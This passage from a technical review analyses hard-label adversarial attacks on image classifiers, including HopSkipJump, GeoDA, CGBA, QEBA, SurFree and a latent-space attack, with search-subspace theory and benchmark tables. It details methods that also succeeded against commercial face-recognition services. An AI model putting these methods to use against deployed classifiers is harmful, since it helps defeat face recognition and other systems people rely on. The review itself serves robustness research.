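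An experiment by Reza and colleagues also suggests that untargeted boundaries are not flat all the way from the starting point. For 1,000 ImageNet images, they estimated the normal at the first boundary point and used that estimate for both a straight search and a semicircular one. The semicircular search did much better at every number of probes. On a flat boundary, the two should perform almost equally, because a random starting direction contains so little information about the normal. With 100 probes, the formula above predicts a difference of less than 1%.

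But closer to x, CGBA's results support treating the boundary as flat in untargeted attacks. CGBA's path is ideal for a flat boundary and CGBA-H's for a curved one, and in untargeted attacks on ResNet-50, CGBA did slightly better than CGBA-H from 2,500 queries onwards. In targeted attacks on ImageNet, CGBA-H performed best at every budget, and at 1,000 queries CGBA did worse than HopSkipJump on three of the four networks despite its smaller search space. Reza and colleagues suggest that a boundary looks flatter from x as b gets closer, which fits the targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, where CGBA overtook CGBA-H at large budgets.

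### TtBA and tests from 2026

*TtBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler rule to choose a direction between the current one and the estimated normal. It combines the two with a weight k on the normal. As k grows from zero, the distance to the boundary first falls and then rises. The attacker uses binary search to find the "bridge" weight, at which the distance returns to its starting value, and then uses two thirds of that weight.

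On a flat boundary, the distance is symmetric around the best direction, so for small turns the best weight would be about half the bridge weight. Two thirds would still give about eight ninths of the possible reduction. The paper presents the two-thirds rule as an observation, and the flat-boundary model does not explain why it would be better than one half. TtBA also detects local optima and tries to escape from them. According to *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, it uses curvature to do this. In tests on five datasets, including ImageNet, TtBA outperformed earlier attacks in most cases.

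*Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision-based Attacks* (Duwe, Münz and Hoos, 2026) later compared CGBA-H with HopSkipJump in untargeted attacks on 200 images per network. It added up the distances over 30,000 queries, so a lower total is better. CGBA-H did much worse than HopSkipJump on the two ResNets but better on VGG-16 and ViT.

| Network | HopSkipJump | CGBA-H | DACES |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 122,970 | 377,780 | 107,729 |
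| ResNet-101 | 129,996 | 435,364 | 114,174 |
| VGG-16 | 85,002 | 78,872 | 90,308 |
| ViT | 218,035 | 103,177 | 214,425 |

Duwe and colleagues left out plain CGBA because it failed in most cases. The semicircle always crosses the boundary, so a problem with the code or settings is a more likely cause than curvature. However, Khine and colleagues found a similar pattern with SSIM, a measure of visual similarity on which 1 means identical. After 10,000 untargeted queries on ResNet-50, HopSkipJump's images scored 0.936 and CGBA's 0.892, while on a vision transformer HopSkipJump's scored 0.940 and CGBA's 0.993. SSIM does not measure L2 distance, but two separate tests make it less safe to assume that CGBA's advantage holds for every network.

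DACES, Duwe and colleagues' own attack, makes no assumption about the boundary's shape. It repeatedly draws a population of 23 random perturbations and uses the best ones to adjust the distribution for the next population. To save queries, it tests only the perturbation closest to x until the population reaches the boundary. Duwe and colleagues took the smallest perturbation found for each ImageNet image by DACES, HopSkipJump, CGBA-H, Triangle Attack and an older evolutionary attack. The average L2 size of these perturbations was 1.44, compared with 2.26 when DACES was left out.

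## Restricting the search to low-frequency and learned subspaces

A better search path uses the estimated normal more effectively but doesn't make the estimate more accurate. In the running example, 1,000 probes spread over 150,528 dimensions give an alignment of only 0.065. The attacker can raise this without extra queries by drawing the probes from a subspace that contains an unusually large part of the normal. Most attacks use low image frequencies, and some use directions learned from other networks.

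### The discrete cosine transform

The discrete cosine transform (DCT) rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns. Along a row of N pixels, numbered i = 0 to N − 1, the pattern with frequency j is

cos(π(i + ½)j / N).

At j = 0 the pattern is constant. At j = 1 it falls steadily from one end of the row to the other, and at the highest frequency it changes sign from each pixel to the next. In two dimensions, each pattern is the product of a horizontal wave and a vertical one. The transform gives each pattern a weight, called a coefficient, and there are as many coefficients as pixel values.

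For a row of four pixels, the two lowest-frequency patterns, scaled to length 1, are (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and (0.65, 0.27, −0.27, −0.65). Adding them with coefficients 0.6 and 0.8, and leaving out the other two patterns, gives the probe (0.82, 0.52, 0.08, −0.22), which also has length 1 and changes smoothly along the row.

A full-frame DCT can restrict the search to low frequencies across the whole image. For a 224 by 224 colour image, an attacker might keep the lowest quarter of the frequencies in each direction, which leaves 56 × 56 × 3 = 9,408 coefficients, a sixteenth of the total. To draw a probe, the attacker fills these with random numbers, sets the others to zero and inverts the transform. The result looks like soft blotches instead of grain. The attacker then queries and averages the probes as in the full space.

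The other common version, used in JPEG compression, cuts the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and transforms each one separately. Every block has 64 coefficients per colour, and changing one affects only that block.

### What a subspace gains and what it costs

The alignment formula for Gaussian probes extends to a subspace. The following calculation is not from the papers, though QEBA's theorem, described below, gives a similar result. The calculation assumes a flat boundary through b and an m-dimensional subspace in which the probes have equal variance in every direction. Let s be the share of the normal's squared length that lies in the subspace.

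The answers depend only on the normal's projection onto the subspace, so the attacker is in effect estimating that projection in m dimensions. The projection has an alignment of √s with the true normal. Multiplying this by the alignment of the estimate with the projection gives

alignment ≈ √s / √(1 + πm/(2N)).

When N is much smaller than m, this is √(sd/m) times the alignment in the full space, so the subspace helps only if s is larger than m/d. A randomly chosen subspace has s equal to m/d on average, so it does not help.

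The table compares the full space with a subspace of 9,408 dimensions, assuming that s = 0.5.

| Probes | Alignment, full space | Alignment, subspace |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 0.065 | 0.18 |
| 20,000 | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.90 | 0.70 |

In the running example, restricting the search to the subspace reduces the final distance from 15.4 to 5.6 for GeoDA's restart from x with 1,000 probes, and from 8.4 to 4.9 for CGBA's semicircular search. Alignment in the subspace can never exceed √s, or 0.71, so the full space gives the better estimate with enough probes, which under these assumptions means more than about 207,000.

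The same limit applies to distance. A change of length r within the subspace moves the image at most r√s towards the boundary, so the smallest change that reaches it is h/√s, or 1.41h for s = 0.5. GeoDA and qFool cannot get below this, because they search from x along an estimate that lies in the subspace. Attacks that keep the direction from x to b can also use their starting direction, but this rarely lowers the limit by much.

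### Evidence from qFool and GeoDA

Liu and colleagues tuned the size of qFool's low-frequency subspace on 250 ImageNet training images. The best sizes for three networks were between 70 by 70 and 90 by 90 frequencies, and they chose 75 by 75. They then ran untargeted attacks on 50 images with up to 10,000 queries. They report mean squared changes, which the table gives as root-mean-square changes in levels out of 255.

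| Network | Full space | Subspace | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 27% |
| ResNet-50 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 37% |
| Inception-v3 | 4.0 | 3.4 | 15% |

Their explanation is that a fixed number of probes covers a small subspace more evenly than a large one, so the errors cancel better. This is only part of the reason, because errors would cancel just as well in a random subspace of the same dimension, where the improvement only makes up for the part of the normal that is lost. Low frequencies help because they contain more of the normal than such a random subspace does.

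GeoDA restricts its search to a subspace through the covariance matrix of its probes. It gives equal variance to m low-frequency patterns and none to the others. The matrix then has no inverse, so the attacker can recover only the projection of the boundary's normal onto the subspace. Rahmati and colleagues report that using the subspace reduces the L2 perturbation size by about 27%.

This figure depends strongly on the query budget. In their main comparison, the reduction was 31% at 1,000 queries, 25% at 5,000 and only 5% at 20,000. The trade-off predicts a shrinking gain, but with s = 0.5 the subspace should have kept its advantage for longer. The share may be smaller than 0.5, or the boundary's curvature may limit both versions by 20,000 queries.

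In the L-infinity attack, restricting the search to the subspace reduced the perturbation size by more than half at all three budgets. This attack takes the sign of each entry of the estimate, which produces a pattern with sharp edges that lies outside the subspace. The h/√s limit therefore does not apply to this attack, which may be why the gain lasted.

### SurFree's transforms and shaped noise

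SurFree does not need to estimate the normal, but it also benefits from a good subspace, because a random direction from one has a larger component along the normal. Maho and colleagues draw each chosen coefficient at random from −1, 0 and 1. They can then multiply it by a function of the matching coefficient in the original image, so that the change is strongest in the patterns that are already strong in that image. Watermark designers use the same idea, called masking, because noise is harder to see in busy parts of a picture.

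The experiments compared three versions of this shaping. A constant function ignores the image. The identity function makes the noise proportional to the image's coefficients, which concentrates the change on a few very large coefficients when the image has sharp edges. The function tanh is a compromise between the two because it rises at first and then levels off at 1. The table gives mean L2 perturbation sizes on ImageNet.

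| Space | Coefficients kept | Shaping | 100 queries | 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | All | None | 27.23 | 17.20 |
| Full-frame DCT | 50% | Constant | 26.50 | 15.35 |
| Full-frame DCT | 25% | Constant | 32.08 | 21.23 |
| 8 by 8 DCT | 50% | Constant | 19.49 | 10.69 |
| 8 by 8 DCT | 25% | Constant | 18.26 | 9.93 |
| 8 by 8 DCT | 50% | Identity | 20.11 | 11.96 |
| 8 by 8 DCT | 25% | Identity | 20.29 | 12.22 |
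| 8 by 8 DCT | 50% | tanh | 17.38 | 10.22 |
| 8 by 8 DCT | 25% | tanh | 18.20 | 10.61 |

Maho and colleagues chose tanh shaping with 50% of the block coefficients, which did best at 100 queries. At 1,000 queries, unshaped noise with 25% of the coefficients did slightly better. Shaping therefore does little to reduce the L2 size of the perturbation, and its main benefit should be making the changes harder to see.

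The gap between the two transforms is much larger and harder to explain. Maho and colleagues attribute it to the blocks' better balance between precision in space and precision in frequency. But if both versions keep the lowest frequencies in each direction, a quarter of the coefficients covers nearly the same frequency range in both. Without shaping, the random draws also vary about equally in all directions of the subspace, so the choice of patterns used to describe it should matter little. The two versions should therefore perform similarly, but one left perturbations twice as large as the other.

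The full-frame result at 25% is odd. Under the flat-boundary model, a result worse than the pixel-space one would mean that the lowest quarter of the frequencies contains only about 16% of the normal's squared length, less than a random quarter would. The block result implies about 75%. These figures are rough, since the same calculation for half of the block coefficients gives an impossible 129%. Still, a low-frequency subspace that does worse than a random one contradicts the qFool and GeoDA results, and a difference in the code or the choice of coefficients seems a likely cause.

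### QEBA's three subspaces

Li, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *QEBA*, kept HopSkipJump's routine and changed only where the probes come from. They compared three subspaces, each with 9,408 dimensions for a 224 by 224 colour image:

- QEBA-S draws random noise on a 56 by 56 grid and enlarges it to full size by interpolation, so neighbouring pixels change together.
- QEBA-F keeps the lowest quarter of the full-frame DCT frequencies in each direction.
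- QEBA-I learns its directions from other models. The attacker computes gradients for 280,000 ImageNet images, averaged over five networks, and uses principal component analysis to find the 9,408 directions that capture the most variation among them.

QEBA-I relies on different networks having similar gradients. The surrogate's gradients only need to tend to lie in the same subspace as the target's, and don't have to match them on any particular image.

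Theorem 1 of the QEBA paper gives limits on the expected alignment when the probes are perpendicular to one another. In the notation used here, the upper limit is

c √(sN/m),

where c is close to 0.80 for large m. The alignment approaches this value as the probe radius δ shrinks to zero. For m = 9,408, N = 1,000 and s = 0.5 it is 0.184, compared with 0.178 for independent Gaussian probes. On a curved boundary, the lower limit is the same expression multiplied by

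2(1 − (Lδ / (2‖∇S(b)‖))²)^((m−1)/2) − 1.

This factor is closer to 1 when m is small, so an attacker who works in a subspace can use longer probes before the guarantee weakens.

Li and colleagues also report a measured value for the normal's share, which the other papers leave out. The gradient's projection onto a subspace with a sixteenth of the dimensions was half as long as the full gradient. The share s is a ratio of squared lengths, so it is 0.25, half the value assumed above. With 1,000 probes, this smaller share lowers the alignment from 0.18 to 0.13 and raises the smallest reachable distance from 1.41h to 2h. For 100 probes, the paper gives an alignment of about 0.06, but its own theorem gives 0.04. That is still twice the full-space value, so the subspace is clearly worthwhile.

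The experiments used targeted attacks on 50 pairs of ImageNet images with ResNet-18. The table shows the share of pairs for which each attack reduced the root-mean-square change to about 8 levels or less, with the share for about 2.5 levels or less in brackets.

| Attack | 5,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 16% (2%) | 50% (6%) | 84% (28%) |
| QEBA-S | 40% (8%) | 74% (32%) | 98% (70%) |
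| QEBA-F | 42% (6%) | 76% (30%) | 96% (66%) |
| QEBA-I | 36% (4%) | 74% (20%) | 98% (68%) |

All three versions clearly beat HopSkipJump. Fifty pairs are too few to rank the three, but there is no sign in the results that learning the subspace from five networks works better than enlarging coarse noise. Li and colleagues suggest that 280,000 gradients may be too few to find the best directions in a 150,528-dimensional space.

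QEBA-S and QEBA-F perform almost equally well, which makes sense because both produce smooth noise. The theorem assumes perpendicular basis patterns of equal length, so it does not strictly cover QEBA-S, whose interpolated patterns overlap. The probes therefore vary more in some directions than in others, which tilts the estimate towards the smoother directions.

On a face-recognition network trained to tell 100 people apart, the attacks needed far fewer queries. After 5,000 queries, HopSkipJump got within 2.5 levels on 76% of the pairs, and the three QEBA versions did so on 90% to 96%. Li and colleagues also attacked two commercial face services, Face++ and Microsoft Azure, using one pair of images for each. On Face++, HopSkipJump's image still showed a second pair of eyes after more than 6,000 queries, while QEBA's changes were smaller and smoother.

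### Generative projections and the choice of scale

QEBA's subspaces are linear, so every probe is a weighted sum of fixed patterns. NonLinear-BA, which Mahmood and colleagues include in their survey, replaces the patterns with a generative neural network. The attacker draws a short random vector, and the network turns it into a probe the size of the image. The network can be an autoencoder, which compresses and reconstructs images; a variational autoencoder, its probabilistic version; or a generative adversarial network (GAN).

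A network can represent structure that no linear subspace of the same dimension contains. But negating the network's low-dimensional input does not generally negate the probe it outputs. The usual argument that errors along the boundary cancel relies on this symmetry, so a generative projection can bias the estimate unless training makes its outputs nearly symmetric.

The Progressive-Scale Boundary Attack (PSBA) addresses the size of the subspace. According to Zheng and colleagues, PSBA searches for the best scale at which to draw the probes instead of fixing it in advance.

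The trade-off formula shows why the best scale depends on the number of probes. Suppose, for illustration, that s equals the fourth root of m/d, which gives the assumed 0.5 at 9,408 dimensions. The alignment is then highest when m is about 0.21N. With 1,000 probes, the best subspace has about 210 dimensions, and the alignment is 0.38 instead of 0.18. With 20,000 probes, it has about 4,200 dimensions.

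A very small subspace also has a higher limit on distance, 2.3h for 210 dimensions. Ideally, an attacker would use coarse probes at first, when the image is still far from the boundary's closest point, and finer ones later. The fixed subspaces in qFool, GeoDA and QEBA are a compromise between coarse and fine probes.

### Tilting probes towards another model's normal

If the attacker has full access to a second network, that network's normal at the same image may resemble the target's. GeoDA can use this direction, g, without confining the probes to it. Rahmati and colleagues draw the probes with covariance

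Σ = βI + (1 − β)ggᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix and β is between 0 and 1. The probes have variance 1 along g and β in every other direction. The estimate then points on average along

βn + (1 − β)(g · n)g.

The second term adds a multiple of g to the estimate. If g points away from the adversarial side, g · n is negative and the term reverses g, so the query answers also correct the sign of a transferred direction. A larger β makes the attacker rely less on g.

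For g to help much, β has to be very small. In the running example, if g has an alignment of 0.2 with the target's normal, the flat-boundary model with 1,000 probes and β = 0.5 gives an estimate with an alignment of 0.066. This is hardly better than 0.065 without g, because doubling the variance along one direction among 150,528 makes almost no difference. With β = 0.001, the alignment rises to 0.18. The risk of using g is small, because even if it were perpendicular to the normal, the alignment would stay at about 0.065 with either value of β.

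Rahmati and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 and took g from a DeepFool attack on ResNet-34. They report a significant improvement, but this is a favourable case because the two networks belong to the same family. The earlier ARS-OPT results, in which two surrogate networks improved the attack more than momentum did, also support using other models' gradients in this way.

### Searching an autoencoder's latent space

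Latent Geometric Chords (LGC), the 2026 attack by Khine and colleagues, moves the entire search into the compressed representation of an autoencoder. The encoder turns the original image x into a short vector z₀, and the decoder G turns such vectors back into images. The attacker draws probes around a latent boundary point and follows CGBA's semicircle there. For each latent vector z, the attacker queries the image

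x + G(z) − G(z₀),

with pixel values clipped to the allowed range.

The subtraction removes the blur that both reconstructions share. Querying G(z) directly would be simpler, but the decoder loses detail, so every query would be a slightly blurred version of x. When Khine and colleagues left out the subtraction, the images lost fine detail and their colours shifted.

They call the difference G(z) − G(z₀) a chord because it connects two points on the surface of images that the decoder can produce. Their theorem states that the set of all chords has at most twice as many dimensions as the latent space. They present this as a doubling of the search space, but an upper limit does not show that the number of dimensions increases. In the attack, z₀ is also fixed for each image, so the available changes form a shifted copy of the decoder's surface, which has at most as many dimensions as the latent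 space.

Khine and colleagues tested the attack on 200 ImageNet images per network in the untargeted setting and 200 pairs in the targeted one. The table shows median L2 perturbation sizes after 10,000 queries. CGBA and CGBA-H drew their probes from low frequencies, while HopSkipJump used all pixels. The last row gives results for a vision transformer (ViT) trained on adversarial examples.

| Network | Untargeted: HopSkipJump | CGBA | LGC | Targeted: HopSkipJump | CGBA-H | LGC |
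|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 3.41 | 5.32 | 1.77 | 18.2 | 50.9 | 11.2 |
| DenseNet-121 | 3.13 | 4.19 | 1.81 | 15.9 | 47.1 | 7.8 |
| VGG-16 | 1.91 | 1.41 | 2.46 | 12.5 | 28.7 | 8.8 |
| ViT | 3.75 | 1.40 | 2.88 | 9.4 | 8.5 | 5.6 |
| ViT, adversarially trained | 8.71 | 1.34 | 1.66 | 36.1 | 13.0 | 11.2 |

LGC is especially fast at the start. After 1,000 untargeted queries on ResNet-50, its median was 4.5, compared with 23.9 for HopSkipJump. By 10,000 queries, CGBA had overtaken it on VGG-16 and both transformers. This is expected with a small search space, where progress is fast but the closest reachable point is farther away.

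The targeted results are less certain. The paper claims a sixfold reduction in perturbation size, but this is relative to plain CGBA, whose mean on ResNet-50 was 77.9 after 10,000 queries. Reza and colleagues had reported a median of 5.4 for the same attack and type of network after 20,000 queries, so something probably went wrong in the newer test. LGC's mean was 12.8, compared with 21.6 for HopSkipJump.

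LGC may also use more than labels to start a targeted attack. Khine and colleagues first encode an image of the target class as a latent vector. If the image produced from that vector falls outside the class, they adjust the vector with up to 50 steps of gradient descent on a classification loss. They do not say which network supplies the loss. If that network is the target model, these steps require access that a hard-label attacker does not have.

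The autoencoder's training data does not have to match the target's closely. An autoencoder trained on ImageNet also worked against networks that classify scenes and faces. When Khine and colleagues replaced their VGG-16 autoencoder with one based on ResNet-50, the median for targeted attacks on the vision transformer rose only from 5.6 to 6.2, but the mean rose from 6.3 to 10.9, so a few images became much harder to attack.

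### Why low frequencies work, and on which models

Li and colleagues reason that low frequencies contain most of an image's important information, including its gradient, and that high frequencies are mostly noise, but they do not test this directly. A plausible explanation is that photographs vary smoothly, so most of the patterns a classifier can learn from them are also smooth. Convolution and pooling layers also combine neighbouring pixels, which tends to cancel changes that alternate from one pixel to the next.

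The share that Li and colleagues measured supports a weaker claim than theirs. If a sixteenth of the dimensions contains a quarter of the normal's squared length, the classifier is about five times as sensitive, in terms of squared components, to a typical direction inside the subspace as to one outside it. Three quarters of its total sensitivity is still outside. Low frequencies are therefore a good place to use a limited number of queries, but they do not contain nearly all of the adversarial directions.

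This seems to contradict Khine and colleagues' description of pixel-space attacks as exploiting mainly brittle high-frequency features, but the grainy look of the changes these attacks make is weak evidence about the classifier. An estimate with an alignment of 0.065 consists almost entirely of sampling error, which spreads evenly over all frequencies. About fifteen sixteenths of the error therefore lies outside the lowest sixteenth of the frequencies, whatever the network is sensitive to.

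Smooth probes also appear to work on vision transformers, even though these models divide the image into patches and lack the usual pooling layers. In the table above, CGBA's median on the standard transformer was less than half of HopSkipJump's, and Duwe and colleagues found a similar advantage for CGBA-H. Both comparisons also change the search path, so they cannot isolate the effect of the subspace. Xu and colleagues came closer by testing ARS-OPT with and without a subspace. On the Swin Transformer, the subspace nearly halved the mean perturbation size.

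The evidence for adversarially trained models is more limited but consistent with this. Adversarial training more than doubled HopSkipJump's median on the vision transformer, from 3.75 to 8.71, but left CGBA's almost unchanged at about 1.4. The training may have removed much of the network's sensitivity to fine noise but left its sensitivity to smooth changes. However, this result comes from one network, and the two attacks again differ in their search paths as well as their probes.

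Zheng and colleagues found in their benchmark that adversarial examples transferred better between models with the same type of training, and they attribute this to the models relying on the same frequencies. This is indirect evidence that a subspace learned from ordinary networks, or a normal transferred from them, may be less useful against an adversarially trained network, even if low frequencies in general still work.

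## Perturbation sizes reached at fixed query budgets

Researchers usually compare hard-label attacks by the typical distance between the original and adversarial images after a fixed number of queries, or by the share of images for which the attack gets within a fixed distance. Both numbers depend on the images, the starting points and the code as well as on the attack. For example, HopSkipJump's median distance on an ImageNet ResNet-50 is up to 2.2 times as large in the GeoDA paper as in the HopSkipJump paper.

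### HopSkipJump's own results

Chen and colleagues attacked a 20-layer ResNet on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, spread evenly over the ten classes, and a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet images from ten randomly selected classes. The networks classified all of these images correctly before the attack. Untargeted attacks started from the original image blended with noise, and targeted attacks started from a random image of the target class. The table shows median distances.

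| Dataset | Norm | Goal | 1,000 queries | 5,000 | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L2 | Untargeted | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10 | L2 | Targeted | 2.53 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| ImageNet | L2 | Untargeted | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| ImageNet | L2 | Targeted | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity | Untargeted | 0.023 | 0.008 | 0.005 |
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity | Targeted | 0.134 | 0.028 | 0.010 |
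| ImageNet | L-infinity | Untargeted | 0.057 | 0.017 | 0.007 |
| ImageNet | L-infinity | Targeted | 0.329 | 0.219 | 0.091 |

The L2 sizes for the two datasets are easier to compare as root-mean-square changes, because an ImageNet image has 49 times as many pixel values. After 20,000 queries, the typical change in untargeted attacks is about 0.6 levels out of 255 on both datasets. In targeted attacks it is 1.0 level on CIFAR-10 and 7.2 on ImageNet. So with enough queries, the larger images barely protect against untargeted attacks but still make targeted attacks much harder.

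The number of classes also affects perturbation size. CIFAR-100 has images of the same size as CIFAR-10 but ten times as many classes. After 20,000 queries on a ResNet, the median untargeted perturbation was 0.06 on CIFAR-100, half that on CIFAR-10, while the median targeted perturbation was 0.29 instead of 0.21. This makes sense because with more classes, some wrong class is likely to be nearby, but any particular one is harder to reach.

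HopSkipJump found smaller perturbations than both the Boundary Attack and the earlier Opt method at all three budgets in nearly every test. Which of the other two did better depended on the budget. In untargeted L2 attacks on ImageNet, Opt's median perturbation after 5,000 queries was 13.91, compared with 31.95 for the Boundary Attack. After 20,000 queries, the Boundary Attack was ahead, with a median of 2.71 compared with 5.26 for Opt. Comparing attacks at a single budget can therefore give the wrong idea of which is better in general.

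### GeoDA's comparison

Rahmati and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 on 350 randomly selected ImageNet images, all correctly classified. All the attacks were untargeted, and the table again shows medians.

| Attack | L2, 1,000 queries | 5,000 | 20,000 | L-infinity, 1,000 queries | 5,000 | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 47.92 | 24.67 | 5.13 | 0.297 | 0.185 | 0.052 |
| qFool | 16.05 | 7.52 | 1.12 | – | – | – |
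| HopSkipJump | 14.56 | 4.01 | 1.85 | 0.062 | 0.031 | 0.012 |
| GeoDA, full space | 11.76 | 3.35 | 1.06 | 0.053 | 0.022 | 0.009 |
| GeoDA, subspace | 8.16 | 2.51 | 1.01 | 0.022 | 0.008 | 0.003 |

GeoDA produces the smallest median perturbations at every budget in both norms. Its lowest L-infinity median, 0.003, is less than one pixel level (1/255), so an 8-bit image file could not store the change exactly.

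Rahmati and colleagues write that HopSkipJump catches up with GeoDA as the number of queries grows, but in their table the gap narrows only in absolute terms. Full-space GeoDA's median L2 perturbation is 19% below HopSkipJump's at 1,000 queries, 16% below at 5,000 and 43% below at 20,000. qFool, the weakest of the three normal-estimating attacks at 1,000 and 5,000 queries, almost matches GeoDA at 20,000.

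A table in the paper's appendix lists the same three full-space medians, 11.76, 3.35 and 1.06, for budgets of 500, 2,000 and 10,000 queries. The two sets of budgets conflict, and the larger set is more likely to be right because it fits the numbers of rounds that GeoDA reportedly ran. Someone may have copied the appendix headings from the paper's table for sparse attacks, which uses the smaller budgets. A reader who relied on the appendix would think GeoDA needed about half as many queries as it did.

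The appendix also gives medians of 17.91, 6.38 and 1.87 for a ResNet-101 in the same three columns. These are 52% to 90% larger than the ResNet-50 figures. Changing the network, even within the same family, can therefore affect the perturbation size more than choosing between GeoDA and HopSkipJump.

### SurFree's test at small budgets

Maho and colleagues attacked a ResNet-18 using 350 ImageNet images that it classified correctly. They gave every attack the same first adversarial image so that none had a better start. For each image, they scored an attack by the closest adversarial image it had queried so far, so a bad final step didn't worsen its score.

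The table shows the share of images for which each untargeted attack got within an L2 distance of 10 or 5. These distances correspond to root-mean-square changes of about 6.6 and 3.3 levels.

| Attack | Within 10, 500 queries | 1,000 | 2,000 | Within 5, 500 queries | 1,000 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 13% | 23% | 40% | 7% | 9% | 13% |
| GeoDA | 25% | 52% | 70% | 14% | 21% | 39% |
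| QEBA | 32% | 46% | 69% | 17% | 30% | 47% |
| SurFree | 44% | 57% | 73% | 23% | 31% | 50% |

SurFree led clearly at 500 queries but only slightly afterwards. At 1,000 queries, it got within a distance of 5 on 31% of the images, compared with 30% for QEBA, a difference of three or four images.

At 10,000 queries the order had changed, and QEBA had the smallest mean distance, 2.09, followed by SurFree with 2.72, HopSkipJump with 3.48 and GeoDA with 4.63. QEBA overtook SurFree at around 3,750 queries. The HopSkipJump figure is for a version that starts with 10 probes per iteration instead of the usual 100.

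Maho and colleagues noticed that QEBA's adversarial images often kept the wrong label of the random starting point, even when another wrong class was probably closer, and that the attack sometimes ended in a distant local minimum.

### Why HopSkipJump's results differ

Four papers give median L2 sizes for untargeted HopSkipJump attacks on an ImageNet ResNet-50.

| Paper | Images | 1,000 queries | 5,000 | 20,000 |
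|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 100 | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| GeoDA | 350 | 14.56 | 4.01 | 1.85 |
| CGBA | 1,000 | 13.42 | 3.76 | 1.79 |
| LGC | 200 | 23.87 | 5.84 | – |

The GeoDA and CGBA papers agree closely, but their tests may share code because GeoDA's lead author also co-wrote the CGBA paper. SurFree's test supports their results. In that test, HopSkipJump's perturbations after 1,000 queries were no larger than 10 on 23% of the images and no larger than 30 on 88%, and interpolation puts the median at about 16. In the original test, however, more than half were no larger than 10 after the same number of queries.

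The medians in the HopSkipJump and GeoDA papers differ by factors of 1.5, 1.7 and 2.2, and chance is unlikely to explain such gaps. Suppose the distances are log-normally distributed, with a spread matching the LGC test at 5,000 queries, where HopSkipJump's mean was 47% above its median. The medians of random samples of 100 and 350 images would then differ by a factor of more than 1.3 only about one time in twenty. This estimate is not from the papers. Taking the 100 images from only ten classes adds some uncertainty, but probably not enough to explain the largest gap.

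The original images were probably not much easier to attack either, because easier images should also have improved HopSkipJump's targeted results. Its targeted medians of 72.0, 38.8 and 10.95 are instead somewhat worse than the 64.3, 34.6 and 8.0 in the CGBA paper.

The starting point is a more plausible cause, since researchers can add the initial noise for an untargeted attack in different ways. The Boundary Attack moves slowly at first, so its early perturbation sizes hint at where it started. Its median after 1,000 queries was 36.9 in the HopSkipJump paper and 47.9 in the GeoDA paper, which suggests that the GeoDA tests started farther away.

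But a distant start cannot explain the whole gap between the two sets of HopSkipJump results. After 5,000 queries, the Boundary Attack reached a smaller perturbation in the GeoDA paper, at 24.7 against 32.0, so its code or settings must have differed too. The effect of a distant start should also fade as an attack proceeds, but the HopSkipJump gap grows. Differences in HopSkipJump's code or settings therefore probably explain at least part of the gap.

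Miscounted queries would not explain why HopSkipJump did worse in the GeoDA test than in its own paper. If the reported iteration counts are exact, HopSkipJump used slightly more queries in the GeoDA test than the two smaller budgets allowed.

### Why GeoDA's lead disappears

GeoDA finds smaller perturbations than HopSkipJump at 20,000 queries in the GeoDA paper, but larger ones at 10,000 queries in the SurFree paper. The two tests used different networks, and one reports medians while the other reports means.

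The mean perturbation can be much larger than the median, because a few difficult images can raise the mean without changing the median. Khine and colleagues report both in their LGC paper. For untargeted HopSkipJump on a ResNet-50, the mean was 29.0 and the median 23.9 after 1,000 queries. After 10,000 queries, they were 4.7 and 3.4. The difference can be far larger in targeted attacks. Sign-OPT had a mean of 65.0 and a median of 23.6 on a vision transformer after 10,000 queries.

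However, a difference in network or statistic is not needed to produce the reversal. The CGBA paper also used a ResNet-50 and medians, and in its tests GeoDA had a smaller median perturbation than HopSkipJump at 1,000 queries (8.41 against 13.42) but a larger one at 20,000 (2.20 against 1.79). Two later tests thus agree that GeoDA is fast at first and then falls behind, and only the GeoDA paper reports it ahead at large budgets.

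GeoDA's subspace may be part of the reason, since it limits how small the perturbation can get. In SurFree's test, GeoDA searched 5,625 DCT coefficients, while HopSkipJump searched all pixels. But this explanation does not fit GeoDA's own table, where the subspace version still found slightly smaller perturbations than the full-space version at 20,000 queries.

The settings for such transforms are easy to get wrong. Maho and colleagues describe their version of QEBA as a reduction to 25% in the full-frame DCT. The original QEBA kept the lowest quarter of the frequencies in each direction, or a sixteenth of the coefficients. If Maho and colleagues meant a quarter of all the coefficients, their search space was four times as large as the original.

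GeoDA's results also depend on where the query budget falls within a round, because the attack improves its image only at the end of each round. On its usual schedule, the eleventh round ends after about 7,100 queries and the twelfth after about 10,100, so at 10,000 queries the attack would still have the image it found at 7,100. Judging by the rate of progress in GeoDA's table, this would make the reported distance about 25% larger than if the budget had matched the end of a round.

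Plotting distance against iterations hides such plateaus. Maho and colleagues criticize earlier papers for this, which is not quite fair to Chen and colleagues, whose main graphs have queries on the horizontal axis. Even on such a graph, though, a line joining the results of successive iterations hides the plateaus, because it shows steady improvement while the attacker is still sending probes.

All of this affects large budgets more than small ones. At 1,000 queries, interpolating the success rates in the SurFree paper gives medians of about 9.6 for GeoDA and 8.3 for SurFree, close to the 8.41 and 8.44 in the CGBA paper. Because the two papers agree despite using different ResNets and images, the finding that both attacks are well ahead of HopSkipJump at small budgets is fairly reliable.

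### Success within an L-infinity limit

When the L-infinity norm measures the change, attacks that flip signs are strong alternatives to those that estimate the normal. RayS, a 2020 attack, moves every pixel value up or down by the same amount and flips whole blocks of signs to find a direction in which the boundary is closer. GuidedRay adds a search for a good starting pattern. SignFlip, the hard-label attack that did well in the survey by Suya and colleagues, also flips signs.

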